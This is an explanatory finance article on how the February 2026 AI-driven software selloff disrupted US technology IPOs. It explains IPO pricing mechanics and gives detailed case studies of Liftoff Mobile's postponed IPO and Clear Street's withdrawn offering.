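# The February 2026 AI selloff and the market for technology IPOs

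## How an IPO is priced, and what happened to technology shares in February 2026

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Hopes for US IPOs were high at the start of 2026. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, was preparing to list, as were OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models. Smaller technology companies hoped to follow them. Then, at the start of February, investors sold software companies' shares heavily because they feared that AI would displace those companies. The selloff disrupted three IPOs that were already under way. Liftoff Mobile, which makes advertising technology for phone apps, postponed its IPO; Clear Street, a New York broker, cut the size of its offering and then withdrew it; and AGI, a Brazilian bank, sold fewer shares than planned, at a lower price. Most technology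 companies that had listed in 2025 were already trading below their IPO prices.

Much of the press blamed AI. Judging that explanation requires knowing how banks price shares that have never traded publicly, and which shares fell in February, when, and by how much.

### From the first filing to the first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, by filing a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Most of that document is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its accounts and the terms of the sale. SEC staff check it for gaps and contradictions. They do not judge whether the shares are worth buying, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains.

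Most companies first file a draft confidentially for SEC staff to review. This lets them revise or drop their plans without having shown their accounts to competitors. Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026) allows about four weeks for the staff's first comments and another four to ten weeks before the public filing. In the meantime, the company may privately gauge large investors' interest. It must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts the roadshow, its sales campaign to investors.

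On the roadshow, the chief executive, the finance chief and the underwriters (the investment banks that manage the sale) meet fund managers in person or by video. Gibson Dunn puts the usual length at five to seven days. *IPO Handbook*, a guide by Bonnie, Chu and other lawyers, accountants and advisers who work on these deals, puts it at seven to ten trading days. By this stage the prospectus carries a price range, the band of prices per share at which the banks market the offering. It also shows how much of the offering is primary shares, which are new and raise money for the company, and how much is secondary shares, which existing owners sell for their own gain.

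Investors tell the underwriters how many shares they want and at what price, and the underwriters compile these orders into the order book. The size of an order can depend on the price. Bonnie and colleagues give the example of an investor who will take up to 5% of the offering at $11 a share, only 2% at $13, and nothing above that. By convention, the keenest funds ask for 10% of the shares with no price limit, though they neither expect nor want to receive that many. The book therefore overstates demand. Total orders of 15 to 20 times the shares on offer are not uncommon in a technology IPO.

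These orders are not binding. The company has no binding promise from its banks either, because the two sides sign the underwriting agreement only at pricing, on the last evening. Until then, an IPO can fall apart without anyone breaking a contract. Bonnie and colleagues consider it an odd feature of US listings that a team can work together for months or even years with no written contract.

On that last evening, after the SEC has declared the registration effective and the stock market has closed, the company and its lead underwriters settle the offer price, the final price per share, and sign the underwriting agreement. The underwriters then propose how many shares each investor should receive, favoring those they expect to hold the stock and buy more of it, and the company approves the list. Trading starts the next day. The shares and the money change hands two trading days later.

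Underwriters usually sell about 15% more shares than the offering contains, say 11.5 million in an offering of 10 million, which leaves them 1.5 million short. If the stock falls below the offer price, they can buy the missing shares in the market, which helps support the price. If the stock rises, they use their overallotment option, a right that lasts about 30 days, to buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. Press reports may give the size of an offering with or without those extra shares. The SEC warns that early trading can be misleading. Underwriters may be supporting the price, and few shares are available to trade because founders, employees and early backers have typically agreed not to sell for 180 days.

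### Why a fall in rivals' shares reaches an IPO at once

A private company has no market price, so its underwriters start with the prices of comparable companies, which are listed firms in a similar business. They divide each firm's value by its revenue or profit to get a multiple, apply the multiple to the private company's revenue or profit, and subtract a discount. Bonnie and colleagues say this IPO discount can reach 15% or more. It compensates the first investors for buying a stock with no trading history and no record of reporting earnings in public.

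"Value" here can mean three different things, and press reports of the same deal often use different ones:

- Market value on outstanding shares is the share price times the shares that exist once the offering closes.
- Fully diluted market value counts, in addition, the shares that would come into being if employees and others used their options and similar rights. It is always the larger of the two where such rights exist.
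- Enterprise value is market value plus the company's debt, minus its cash. It is roughly what a buyer of the whole business would have to pay, lenders included, and bankers prefer it for multiples because it lets them compare companies that have borrowed different amounts.

A hypothetical software firm has revenue of $500 million a year and $400 million more debt than cash. It will have 90 million shares outstanding after its IPO, and options would add another 10 million. (This example ignores the cash that option holders pay in.) Its rivals trade at 8 times revenue. A 15% discount brings the firm's own multiple to 6.8 and its enterprise value to $3.4 billion. Subtracting the net debt leaves $3.0 billion for shareholders, or $30 a share, so the underwriters set a range of $28 to $32. At $30 a share, newspapers could correctly report the firm's valuation as $2.7 billion (outstanding shares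 only), $3.0 billion (including options) or $3.4 billion (enterprise value).

Now suppose that during the roadshow the rivals drop to 6 times revenue.

| | Rivals at 8 times revenue | Rivals at 6 times revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's multiple after a 15% discount | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Enterprise value | $3.40 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Fully diluted market value | $3.00 billion | $2.15 billion |
| Market value on outstanding shares | $2.70 billion | $1.94 billion |
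| Price per share | $30.00 | $21.50 |

The rivals' multiple has fallen by 25%, but the firm's share price has fallen by 28% because its debt hasn't changed. Even at $28 a share, the bottom of the range, the firm would have an enterprise value of $3.2 billion, or 6.4 times revenue, while a fund manager can now buy shares in an established rival at 6 times revenue. Yet the firm has the same customers and revenue as it had a week earlier, and its prospectus still describes the same outlook.

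A listed rival can wait out a bad week because it has no stock to sell, but a company on its roadshow has days to decide whether to lower the price, sell fewer shares, or stop. If it stops, it can postpone the IPO and keep its registration in place, or withdraw, which means formally pulling the registration statement. Liftoff faced something close to the invented case in early February. According to IFR's *Software 'shitstorm' grounds Liftoff listing* (2026), the valuation of AppLovin, its closest listed comparison, fell from 40 times to 29 times Ebitda (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) while Liftoff was marketing its shares.

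Companies fairly often price their shares below the range and still go public. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, a long-running set of statistics from the University of Florida, finds that 16% of US IPOs from 2020 to 2025 priced below their original range, 55% within it and 29% above it. The first-day return, the change from the offer price to the first day's close, averaged 6%, 21% and 51% for those groups. The figures cover only completed IPOs. They leave out offerings abandoned during the roadshow, so they understate how often a sale runs into trouble.

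Those first-day gains give rise to another term that comes up whenever a new stock jumps. "Money left on the table" is the number of shares sold in the offering multiplied by the difference between the first day's closing price and the offer price:

money left on the table = shares sold × (first close − offer price)

Figma, a maker of design software, sold about 37 million shares at $33 in July 2025, and the stock closed its first day at $115.50. The difference of $82.50 a share comes to roughly $3 billion for the shares sold, the figure given in the law firm Olshan's *The Wall Street Journal Takes a Look at First Day Stock Pops*. Across all the US IPOs that Ritter tracks, this difference totaled $13.11 billion in 2025, when the offerings raised $38.97 billion. From 1980 to 2025, it totaled about $250 billion, and the offerings raised $1.19 trillion.

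The phrase suggests that the companies could have had this money, which is doubtful. A first close reflects the price of the few shares traded that day, and a company trying to sell its whole offering at that price might have found far fewer buyers. Figma's stock stood at $88.60 two trading days after its first close. When a stock closes below its offer price, the formula gives a negative number, which means the buyers overpaid.

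### The fall in software shares

Software stocks had been sliding for months before February. The usual measure is the S&P 500 software and services index, which covers the large US software and technology services companies in the S&P 500. On 4 February it stood 26% below its October 2025 peak, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). It had dropped nearly 13% over the latest six sessions, so it was already about 15% below the peak before they began. Some of the best-known companies had done much worse. Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow had lost between 44% and 52% in a year, according to IFR's *‘Software-mageddon’ underlines the K-shaped environment for tech bankers* (2026), while investors across the sector paid less for each dollar of earnings.

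A product from Anthropic turned the slide into a rout. On 12 January the company had introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out office tasks of several steps on a user's behalf. On 30 January it released plug-ins that fitted the agent to particular jobs, including legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis, though IFR dates the legal tools to 2 February. Zahn (2026) reported for ABC News, in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, that some investors saw the plug-ins as a replacement for widely used business software.

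A handful of plug-ins had such a large effect because Anthropic, a model developer, was using them to move into what Reuters called the "application layer", the finished tools that businesses pay for. This put it in competition with many software companies that had expected to gain from AI by building it into their own products.

On Tuesday 3 February the index fell nearly 4%. The worst losses were among publishers and data companies. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost almost 16%, the British publisher Relx 14%, and the London Stock Exchange's owner nearly 13%. On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the index fell another 4.6%, its seventh loss in a row according to Fintool's *Software Armageddon* (2026).

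The press reported several easily confused figures for the losses. Reuters put the loss of market value in the S&P 500 software and services index at about $830 billion between 28 January and 4 February. The story's headline gives $1 trillion, which the losses reached only after the next day's fall. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, gives about $1 trillion since 28 January and a fall of around 8% in the week of 2 to 6 February. S&P Global used a different index, the S&P North American Technology Software Index, which by 6 February was down more than 20% for the year while the S&P 500 was flat.

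The run of losses began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins. Their release can therefore explain why the selling was so severe on 3 February, but not how it started or why shares fell from October to late January. James St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, told Reuters that the selloff had "arguably started last quarter", and described it as an awakening to what AI could disrupt. On that reading, AI was the cause from the start and the plug-ins only intensified the selling. This is plausible, but share prices alone cannot confirm it.

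### From software to brokers

The selling soon spread beyond software. On 3 February, shares in Apollo, Blackstone, KKR and similar investment firms fell between 3% and 11% because analysts worried that weak software companies would struggle with their debts. Insurance brokers were hit next, then wealth managers, then real estate brokers, according to *An AI Minefield* (Sosnick, 2026), a market commentary for the broker Interactive Brokers.

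The selloff reached wealth managers on Tuesday 10 February, after Altruist, a startup that serves financial advisers, added tax planning to Hazel, its AI product. Reuters' *US brokerages fall as AI-driven rout extends to financials* reported intraday falls of 6.4% for Charles Schwab, 7% for Raymond James and 8.3% for LPL Financial. All three closed down more than 7%, their worst performance since the previous April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). Wealth managers in Europe fell the next day.

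This second wave is the one relevant to Clear Street, a broker whose shares were due to start trading that Friday. It is also harder to justify than the first. *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026), a trade newsletter from Digital Wealth News, put the loss in market value at more than $20 billion in a day and described the fall as baffling. The tool was a new function on an existing product, and advisers had for years been able to buy software that produced similar results.

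### Whether the fear was sound

The investors who sold argued, roughly, that a software company is worth a high multiple because its customers renew every year and because a competing product takes years and many engineers to build. If AI writes code cheaply, they reasoned, a customer can build a substitute, or a small rival can build one and undercut the incumbent. Matthew Kennedy, a strategist at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, said in CFO Brew's *Software sell-off disrupts February IPOs* (2026) that companies hoping to list must convince investors that their product is not something "a startup with a few developers and Claude can replicate."

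The argument can hold even if no company has lost a customer yet. Analysts typically forecast a company's results three to five years ahead, and most of a fast-growing firm's value comes from the profits it is expected to earn after that. Doubt about those later profits can cut the share price by a quarter even while current results look excellent.

Several people thought the conclusion was far too strong. Mark Murphy, who heads US enterprise software research at JPMorgan, told Reuters that it was an "illogical leap" to go from a new plug-in to the replacement of every layer of critical business software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called the conclusion "illogical", though Nvidia sells chips to both AI developers and software companies and has a financial interest in both. Other analysts pointed out that AI developers lack the specialized data that many of these software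 businesses own. Talley Leger of The Wealth Consulting Group argued that if AI makes software cheaper to write, software companies' costs should fall and their margins should improve.

A different objection is that investors sold without distinguishing between firms, and so were not applying the argument. The Edge Singapore described a "sell-first, ask-questions-later mentality", and there is decent evidence for it. Thomson Reuters fell further than the index, although it owns the kind of specialized data that ought to protect it. On 4 February Nvidia lost 3.4% and Alphabet, which develops its own AI models, lost 2%. It is hard to see why a fear that AI works too well should hurt either company. The Altruist episode is also consistent with this view.

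Indiscriminate selling can make sense when investors can't tell which companies will fail. Matt Witheiler of the investment firm Wellington Management said of software that "some companies will be worth zero", a remark PYMNTS's *AI Unease Derails Big Year for Tech IPOs* (2026) quoted from the Wall Street Journal. Suppose investors expect one software company in four to end up worthless but have no idea which. Every one of them, including the sound ones, should then lose a quarter of its value until there is evidence to tell them apart. A company in the middle of its roadshow is badly placed to wait for that evidence. Its underwriters have to use current valuation multiples, whether the market reached them through careful thought or panic.

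Bill Smith, the founder of Renaissance Capital, thought it was better for public investors to recognize the risk of AI before the year's expected wave of IPOs than after it, since the price would then reflect the risk and most of the planned technology offerings could still go ahead.

### The Citrini report

The last shock of the month came from *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay published on Sunday 22 February by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. The firm wrote it with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have become good enough to replace white-collar workers on a large scale. The workers who lose their jobs stop spending, and the damage spreads to the rest of the economy. By June 2028 in the memo, the S&P 500 is down 38% and unemployment is 10.2%, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) summary for Fortune. Citrini Research and Shah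 called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction".

On the Monday, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 800 points, or a little under 2%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay "may have played a role", but that it is always hard to say why markets move on a given day.

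The White House replied within days. Pierre Yared, acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, called the essay "science fiction", as GMT8 Press' *Official denial* (2026) reported, and said it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics." Yared presumably had in mind the rule that an economy's total output equals its total income, so if machines produce more, somebody receives the proceeds. That is a fair objection to a story in which output booms and everyone is poorer, but it is weaker against the narrower worry that the income would go to the owners of AI, who might spend less of it than the workers had. The trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal.

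The essay widened fears in the IPO market from software companies losing customers to the whole economy losing consumers. It could not have caused the first failures, because ten days earlier Bhandari and Arámburo had reported for Reuters that Clear Street had put off its listing, that Liftoff had done the same the week before, and that AGI had sharply cut its offering on the eve of its debut.

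## Liftoff Mobile: postponed in February, listed in June at a lower price

Liftoff was the first of the three companies to postpone its IPO. It tried again four months later with the same lead banks and almost the same number of existing shares, so comparing the two offerings shows fairly precisely what the delay cost.

### The business and its debt

Liftoff works on both sides of the market for advertising inside phone apps. An app maker that wants new users gives Liftoff a budget and a target, such as a return on each advertising dollar, and Liftoff's software bids for ad slots in other apps. An app maker that wants to earn money from advertising builds Liftoff's code into its app, and the code auctions the slots. Liftoff keeps part of what the advertiser spends and passes on the rest. By March 2026 about 168,000 apps contained its code, according to Liftoff's *Prospectus* of 3 June 2026.

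The software has to predict who will install an app and then spend money in it. Since late 2023 Liftoff has made those predictions with Cortex, a neural network that replaced simpler statistical models. Revenue grew 32% in 2025, to $686 million. Adjusted Ebitda, a version of Ebitda that also leaves out share-based pay and various one-off costs, grew 46% to $374 million. Liftoff nevertheless made a net loss of $23 million, after $127 million of interest and a $45 million non-cash charge connected with an old acquisition.

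The investment firm Blackstone formed Liftoff Mobile in 2021 by merging two businesses it controlled, Liftoff and Vungle. Just before the June IPO, Blackstone owned 56.8% of the shares. General Atlantic, another investment firm, owned 16.3%, which it had bought in 2025 for $425 million. That money went to existing holders, mostly Blackstone, not to Liftoff Mobile.

Most of that interest was on older loans, which Liftoff replaced in September 2025 with a $1.855 billion loan that also paid for a $283 million distribution to its owners. In January Liftoff expected to receive $672.1 million from the IPO after fees and to use $526.4 million of that to repay part of the loan, according to Quartr's *Liftoff Mobile (LFTO) Registration Filing summary* (2026). Like many companies owned by private equity firms, Liftoff would have used new shareholders' money to repay debt it had taken on partly to pay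 its existing owners.

### The first attempt

The roadshow began on Thursday 29 January. Liftoff (2026) offered 25.4 million new shares at $26 to $30 each. Existing holders were to give the underwriters an option to buy another 3.81 million shares, and would have received cash only from the sale of those shares. At $30 a share, Liftoff would have raised $762 million and been valued at $5.17 billion, according to Reuters' *Blackstone-backed Liftoff Mobile targets up to $5.2 billion valuation in US IPO* (2026). At the $28 midpoint, it would have raised $711 million.

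The underwriters had deliberately set a wide price range, IFR reported, because investors disagreed about what the company was worth. The range extended about 7% either side of the midpoint. In the first four days of the following week, shares in AppLovin fell 20.7%. Unity, which sells software to game developers, fell 20.2%, and the advertising technology company Trade Desk fell 13.5%.

Liftoff still looked cheap next to AppLovin. Its target enterprise value of $6.6 billion was 17.6 times its 2025 adjusted Ebitda, 56% below AppLovin's multiple when the roadshow began and 39% below it after the selloff. But investors who had liked the shares at a 56% discount had reason to ask for the same discount again. At AppLovin's new multiple, that discount would have put Liftoff's enterprise value at about 12.8 times Ebitda, or $4.8 billion. Since Liftoff's debt would have stayed the same, the share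 price would have had to drop from $28 to roughly $18, far below the price range.

The sales pitch had also stopped working. One banker told IFR that the pitch was at first that Liftoff was cheap compared with its listed rivals, but that after Anthropic's release it became "we're actually not like those guys". The second pitch undermines the first, since a discount to AppLovin matters only to investors who think the two companies are alike.

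The second story had some merit. Liftoff earns a share of advertising spending, while the companies at the center of the selloff mostly sell subscriptions to software that a customer might one day build with AI. Liftoff's core product is itself a neural network. In the prospectus, Liftoff argues that generative AI helps it because more people can make apps, and those apps then have to compete for users. The argument is reasonable, although Liftoff was promoting its own stock when it made it.

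Liftoff was still not a safe purchase. A senior banker who covers software companies told IFR that advertising technology isn't "a repeatable business", because customers use several competing products and suppliers have to compete for their spending every day. Liftoff's existing customers had increased their spending by 24% in a year, which partly offsets this concern. But an investor who accepted that Liftoff was unlike a software company also had to accept that it lacked the steady renewals that make software companies attractive. The same banker had never seen sentiment toward software stocks so bad, and IFR judged that nobody could price a new issue with any confidence about how it would trade.

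Liftoff postponed its IPO on the evening of Thursday 5 February. The company said it was taking more time because of market conditions and that investors had shown strong interest, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Postpones IPO on Technology Selloff* (2026). It formally withdrew the offering on 17 February, according to Renaissance Capital's *Mobile app adtech firm Liftoff Mobile officially withdraws $711 million IPO* (2026).

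### The second attempt

Liftoff filed a new confidential draft on the day of the withdrawal and published its new registration statement on 17 April, according to Renaissance Capital's *Advertising mobile app software Liftoff Mobile refiles for an estimated $700 million* (2026).

On 29 May Liftoff set new terms of 19 million shares at $20 to $22 each. At the midpoint, its fully diluted market value would be $3.9 billion, down from $5.5 billion in January, according to Renaissance Capital's *Advertising mobile app software Liftoff Mobile sets terms for $399 million IPO* (2026). This time the company would supply any overallotment shares, so the owners were no longer selling any.

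Liftoff's business had held up in the meantime. In the first quarter of 2026, while investors were selling software shares, its revenue was 37% higher than a year earlier and it made a net profit of $49 million. Software shares had also recovered most of their losses. InvestGame's *Liftoff Mobile* (2026) puts the S&P 500's software index about 24% above its February low by the time Liftoff returned to the market, and roughly 6% below its January peak. Yet the midpoint of Liftoff's new price range was 25% below the old one. Liftoff and its banks had evidently chosen a price they were sure investors would accept.

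On 3 June Liftoff sold the 19 million shares at $23, above the range, and raised $437 million. Bloomberg's *Blackstone-Backed Liftoff Raises $437 Million in Revived IPO* (2026) gives a market value of $3.83 billion on outstanding shares and an enterprise value of $5.4 billion. That enterprise value is about 13 times adjusted Ebitda for the year to March, close to the multiple that would have restored the original discount to AppLovin in February. The price was $23 rather than close to $18 largely because profits had grown by 11%. Debt was roughly unchanged, so the resulting increase in enterprise value went to shareholders.

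The underwriters then exercised their full overallotment option, which brought the total to 21.85 million shares and about $503 million. Liftoff planned to put $413.8 million of that toward the loan. General Atlantic bought about 1.3 million of the shares.

On 4 June the stock closed its first day at $28.45, 24% above its offer price. That was a good debut but not extreme, since US IPOs priced above their range from 2020 to 2025 rose by an average of 51% on their first day.

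### The share price since June

The gain lasted into August and then disappeared.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Return from offer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June (first close) | $28.45 | +24% |
| 12 August | $25.26 | +10% |
| 13 August | $20.06 | −13% |
| 9 October | $15.41 | −33% |
| 12 November | $18.71 | −19% |

The stock closed at $25.26 on 12 August, according to FinancialContent's *Liftoff Mobile, Inc* (2026), and at $20.06 the next day, according to YCharts' *Liftoff Mobile, Inc. (LFTO)* (2026). Between the two closes, investors had taken in Liftoff's first results as a listed company, which looked good on their face. Revenue rose 35% from a year earlier, and the $4 million net loss included $45 million of non-cash charges, which the company linked to the IPO and other capital markets activity, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Liftoff posts $220m revenue in first results since IPO*.

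The company's forecast is a more likely cause of the 21% fall. Rijo (2026), in *Liftoff swings to $87m profit as US revenue climbs 62%*, calculates that Liftoff had told investors to expect third-quarter revenue of at most about $222 million. That was barely more than the $220 million it had just reported, and it implied that annual growth would slow from 35% to about 24%.

By 9 October the shares were at $15.41, having traded between $15.02 and $30.10 since the listing, according to MarketBeat's *Liftoff Mobile (LFTO) Stock Price, News & Analysis* (2026). Third-quarter results, reported on 12 November, beat the forecast, with revenue up 32% to $237.5 million and a net profit of $86.7 million. Of the pre-tax profit, $15.8 million arose because Liftoff's own shares had lost value, which reduced what it expected to owe under old agreements. Liftoff forecast growth of 26% to 28% for the fourth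 quarter. The stock had closed that day at $18.71 and rose to $21.52 in after-hours trading, still below the offer price. The company still owed its lenders $1.43 billion.

The agreement that barred existing shareholders from selling expired on 1 December, according to MarketBeat (2026). Those shareholders owned about 147 million shares, nearly seven times as many as Liftoff had sold in the IPO.

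AI seems an unlikely cause of this later fall. Liftoff's revenue grew by about a third in each quarter it has reported for 2026, so its customers were not leaving for an AI substitute. A company with this much debt, in a business that IFR calls fickle, can lose a fifth of its value on a cautious forecast in any year.

### What the delay cost

| | February plan, at $28 | June sale, at $23 |
|---|---|---|
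| New shares | 25.4 million | 19.0 million |
| Part of the company sold | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| Proceeds before fees | $711 million | $437 million |
| Market value on outstanding shares | $4.83 billion | $3.83 billion |
| Revenue, latest 12 months | $634 million | $741 million |
| Market value divided by revenue | 7.6 | 5.2 |

The June figures exclude the overallotment shares. The February market value is scaled down from the $5.17 billion that Reuters reported at a price of $30 per share.

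Proceeds fell by $274 million, or 39%, mostly because Liftoff offered 6.4 million fewer shares. Those shares would have raised $179 million at $28 each, but the existing owners kept that part of the company instead. The remaining $95 million came from selling 19 million shares at $5 less each. To raise $437 million at $23, Liftoff had to sell 3.4 million more shares than the 15.6 million it would have needed at $28, a difference of about 2% of the company.

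The delay also cost Liftoff roughly $13 million in interest over the four months to early June, on the $526 million of debt that it had meant to repay in February. This estimate uses an interest rate of about 7.7% a year, inferred from its first-quarter accounts.

Liftoff's valuation fell by 32% relative to revenue, much more than the 18% fall in its share price, because the company had grown in the meantime. The 32% figure slightly overstates the change, because investors in February already had a preliminary figure of about $685 million for 2025 revenue. On that basis, the multiple fell from 7.0 to 5.2, or by 27%.

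Liftoff was valued more highly at its June listing than when General Atlantic bought a minority stake in 2025. General Atlantic paid $425 million for about 14.5% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which values all the shares at $2.9 billion, compared with a market value of $3.83 billion in June. Blackstone's *Liftoff Announces Minority Growth Equity Investment from General Atlantic at $4.3 Billion* (2025) doesn't specify what kind of valuation the $4.3 billion is. Because it exceeds the value of the shares, it must include debt, and InvestGame labels it as enterprise value. The equivalent figure for June, after the debt repayment, is $5.0 billion.

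Liftoff's IPO price was 30% higher than the equivalent of $17.70 per share that General Atlantic paid. The stock options that Liftoff granted to one of its founders in December 2025 are a better sign of how much the selloff lowered the company's value. Their exercise price was $25.17, and companies normally set that price at their best estimate of what a share is worth. The June offer price was 9% below the exercise price.

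Liftoff closed its first day of trading at $28.45, slightly above the midpoint of its February price range. This suggests that the market valued the company in June at what it had asked for in February, and that waiting cost the owners almost nothing except the discount they gave new shareholders. That discount, known as the money left on the table, was $5.45 a share, or $104 million on the 19 million shares and $119 million with the overallotment shares included. About $7 million of this went to General Atlantic on the shares it bought in the offering.

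The comparison makes the delay look better than it was, because it sets a market price against an offer price. If Liftoff had sold shares at $28 in a calm February, they would probably have risen on the first day too, as new stocks usually do. With the same 24% gain, they would have closed at about $34.60. Liftoff's offer price was 18% lower in June than in February, even though the company had grown.

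But the selloff caused that loss, not the wait. By 5 February nobody was offering $28. If the rough figure of $18 is about right, Liftoff would have had to sell about 24 million shares to raise $437 million that week. By waiting, it needed to sell only 19 million. Investors who bought in February would have done badly too. AppLovin fell by about 45% from its January peak to its February low, and Unity by 64%, according to InvestGame. Waiting was almost certainly the right decision, and the interest it cost was small by comparison.

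New shareholders gained the $119 million only if they sold early. At the 12 November close, the 21.85 million shares were worth $94 million less than Liftoff had received for them, so the company had benefited more from the sale than investors who bought in the IPO and held on. Buyers at $28 would have been down by a third.

Blackstone did worse than the offer price suggests. Its 83.8 million shares would have been worth $2.35 billion at the February midpoint. They were worth $2.39 billion at the first close in June but $1.57 billion on 12 November, and Blackstone had not been free to sell any of them by then. If the February IPO had gone ahead with the usual 180-day restriction on selling, Blackstone could have started selling in early August, about a week before the stock closed at $25.26.

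## Clear Street: an offering cut by 65% and then withdrawn

Clear Street announced the terms of its IPO on Wednesday 4 February, the day before Liftoff postponed. Eight days later it cut the price and the number of shares, and that evening it called off the sale. Unlike Liftoff, it has not returned to the market, and AI had less to do with the failure of its IPO than with Liftoff's postponement.

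### A broker that calls itself a technology company

Clear Street began in 2018 as a prime broker, a firm that executes and clears trades for hedge funds and other professional traders, holds their securities, and lends them cash and stock. Clearing a trade means making sure that the shares and the money change hands. A fund with $100 million that wants to own $150 million of shares borrows the difference from its prime broker and pays interest on it. Clear Street has since added investment banking, which includes underwriting other companies' share sales.

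It runs all of this on its own cloud-based software, with a single ledger that records trades and loans as they happen. When it filed for its IPO, Clear Street (2026) described itself as a "financial infrastructure technology company", but Renaissance Capital's *Clear Street Group* classifies it under financials. In an IPO, this label determines which listed firms count as comparable.

Clear Street's revenue looks more like a broker's than a software company's. Financing clients has been the main source of growth, according to *Clear Street*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. That income depends on interest rates, share prices and how much traders want to borrow. A broker also needs more capital as it lends more, while a software company can add a customer at very little cost. But Clear Street kept 99.4% of its institutional and intermediary clients in 2024, according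 to Quartr's *Clear Street Group (CSIG) Registration Filing summary* (2026), a rate few software companies exceed.

Clear Street's revenue rose to $783.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, from $301.9 million a year earlier, and its net income rose to $157.2 million from $20.7 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Broker Clear Street Files for IPO Showing Revenue, Profit Surge* (2026). In January 2026 it closed a private funding round at a $12 billion valuation. The fund manager Baillie Gifford and the Japanese financial group SBI Holdings led the purchase of shares, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought some of the debt sold in the same round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clear Street Said to Close Pre-IPO Round at $12 Billion Value* (2026).

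Investors had valued the company at only $2 billion in April 2023, and the new $12 billion valuation was based on a small share sale in January. Sacra puts that sale at $135 million, or about 1% of the company. Finding a few investors to buy 1% at that valuation is much easier than selling $1 billion of stock at it.

### From launch to withdrawal

On 4 February Clear Street offered 23.8 million shares at $40 to $44 each. BlackRock, the cornerstone investor (a large investor named before pricing), had indicated an interest in buying $200 million of the stock, according to Renaissance Capital's *Capital markets platform Clear Street Group sets terms for $1.0 billion* (2026). Software shares had already been falling for a week, so Clear Street and its banks knew about the selloff when they chose the price range.

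The selling reached listed brokers on Tuesday 10 February. On Wednesday Bloomberg reported that investors were resisting Clear Street's valuation, according to Reuters' *Wall Street broker Clear Street cuts US IPO valuation target* (2026). On Thursday, when it was due to set the final price, Clear Street cut the offering to 13 million shares at $26 to $28 each. Hours later it postponed the IPO. Its shares would have started trading on Friday morning.

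A Clear Street spokesperson blamed market conditions and said that investors had shown strong interest and that the company would reconsider an IPO later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Broker Clear Street Postpones IPO Citing Market Conditions* (2026). Renaissance Capital's glossary entry *Withdrawal* notes that many companies cite market conditions when they withdraw, although the most common reason is too little demand.

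Clear Street formally withdrew the offering on 19 February. On 23 February it announced that it would also deregister its stock.

### The arithmetic of the cut

| | Terms of 4 February | Terms of 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | $40 to $44 | $26 to $28 |
| Shares offered | 23.8 million | 13.0 million |
| Proceeds at the midpoint | $1.0 billion | $351 million |
| BlackRock's $200 million as a share of the deal | 20% | 57% |
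| Left for other investors | $800 million | $151 million |

Clear Street cut the midpoint of its price range by 36%, from $42 to $27, and the number of shares by 45%. Selling 55% as many shares at 64% of the price would have raised 35% of the original proceeds, which matches the 65% cut reported in Renaissance Capital's *Capital markets platform Clear Street Group slashes proposed deal size by 65%* (2026).

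BlackRock's share of the deal nearly tripled, although BlackRock did not offer more money. The amount that Clear Street needed from other investors fell by 81%. Fourteen firms, including Clear Street itself, were managing the sale. By Thursday they evidently did not expect to raise close to $800 million from those other investors at $40 a share or more.

A cornerstone order usually reassures other buyers, because a careful institution has studied the company and wants the stock, but it can deter them when it makes up more than half of the deal. At $27 a share, BlackRock would have taken 7.4 million of the 13 million shares. The remaining 5.6 million were about 2% of the company, and a fund that buys into such a small supply may struggle to sell later without pushing the price down. BlackRock's indication was also not binding, and if it had dropped out, most of the shares would have needed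 other buyers.

Clear Street then gave up on the smaller sale too. Perhaps the underwriters could not find buyers for even $151 million of shares, or found only funds likely to sell immediately. Kat Liu of the research firm IPOX told Bhandari that if demand was missing at such a discount, going ahead would have risked "the stigma of a 'failed' IPO". The owners may also have decided that $27 was too little, though they had proposed that price a few hours earlier.

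The reduced offering was poor value for the company in any case. Its prospectus put net proceeds at $922.4 million for the original offering and $311.8 million for the reduced one, a figure given in Quartr's *Clear Street Group (CSIG) investor relations material* (2026). Fees and expenses would have taken 8% of the original offering and 11% of the reduced one, because roughly $18 million of costs other than the underwriters' fee did not shrink with the deal.

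### Four valuations of the same company

Reuters reported that the cut lowered Clear Street's valuation from $11.8 billion to $7.2 billion. Renaissance Capital put the valuation at $13.3 billion before the cut and, in *Capital markets platform Clear Street officially withdraws $351 million IPO* (2026), at $8.2 billion after it. Both sets of figures are correct but differ because Reuters used the top of the price range and counted outstanding shares, while Renaissance Capital used the midpoint and fully diluted shares.

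| Shares counted | Price used | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | Top of the range | $11.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Outstanding | Midpoint | $11.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Fully diluted | Midpoint | $13.3 billion | $8.2 billion |

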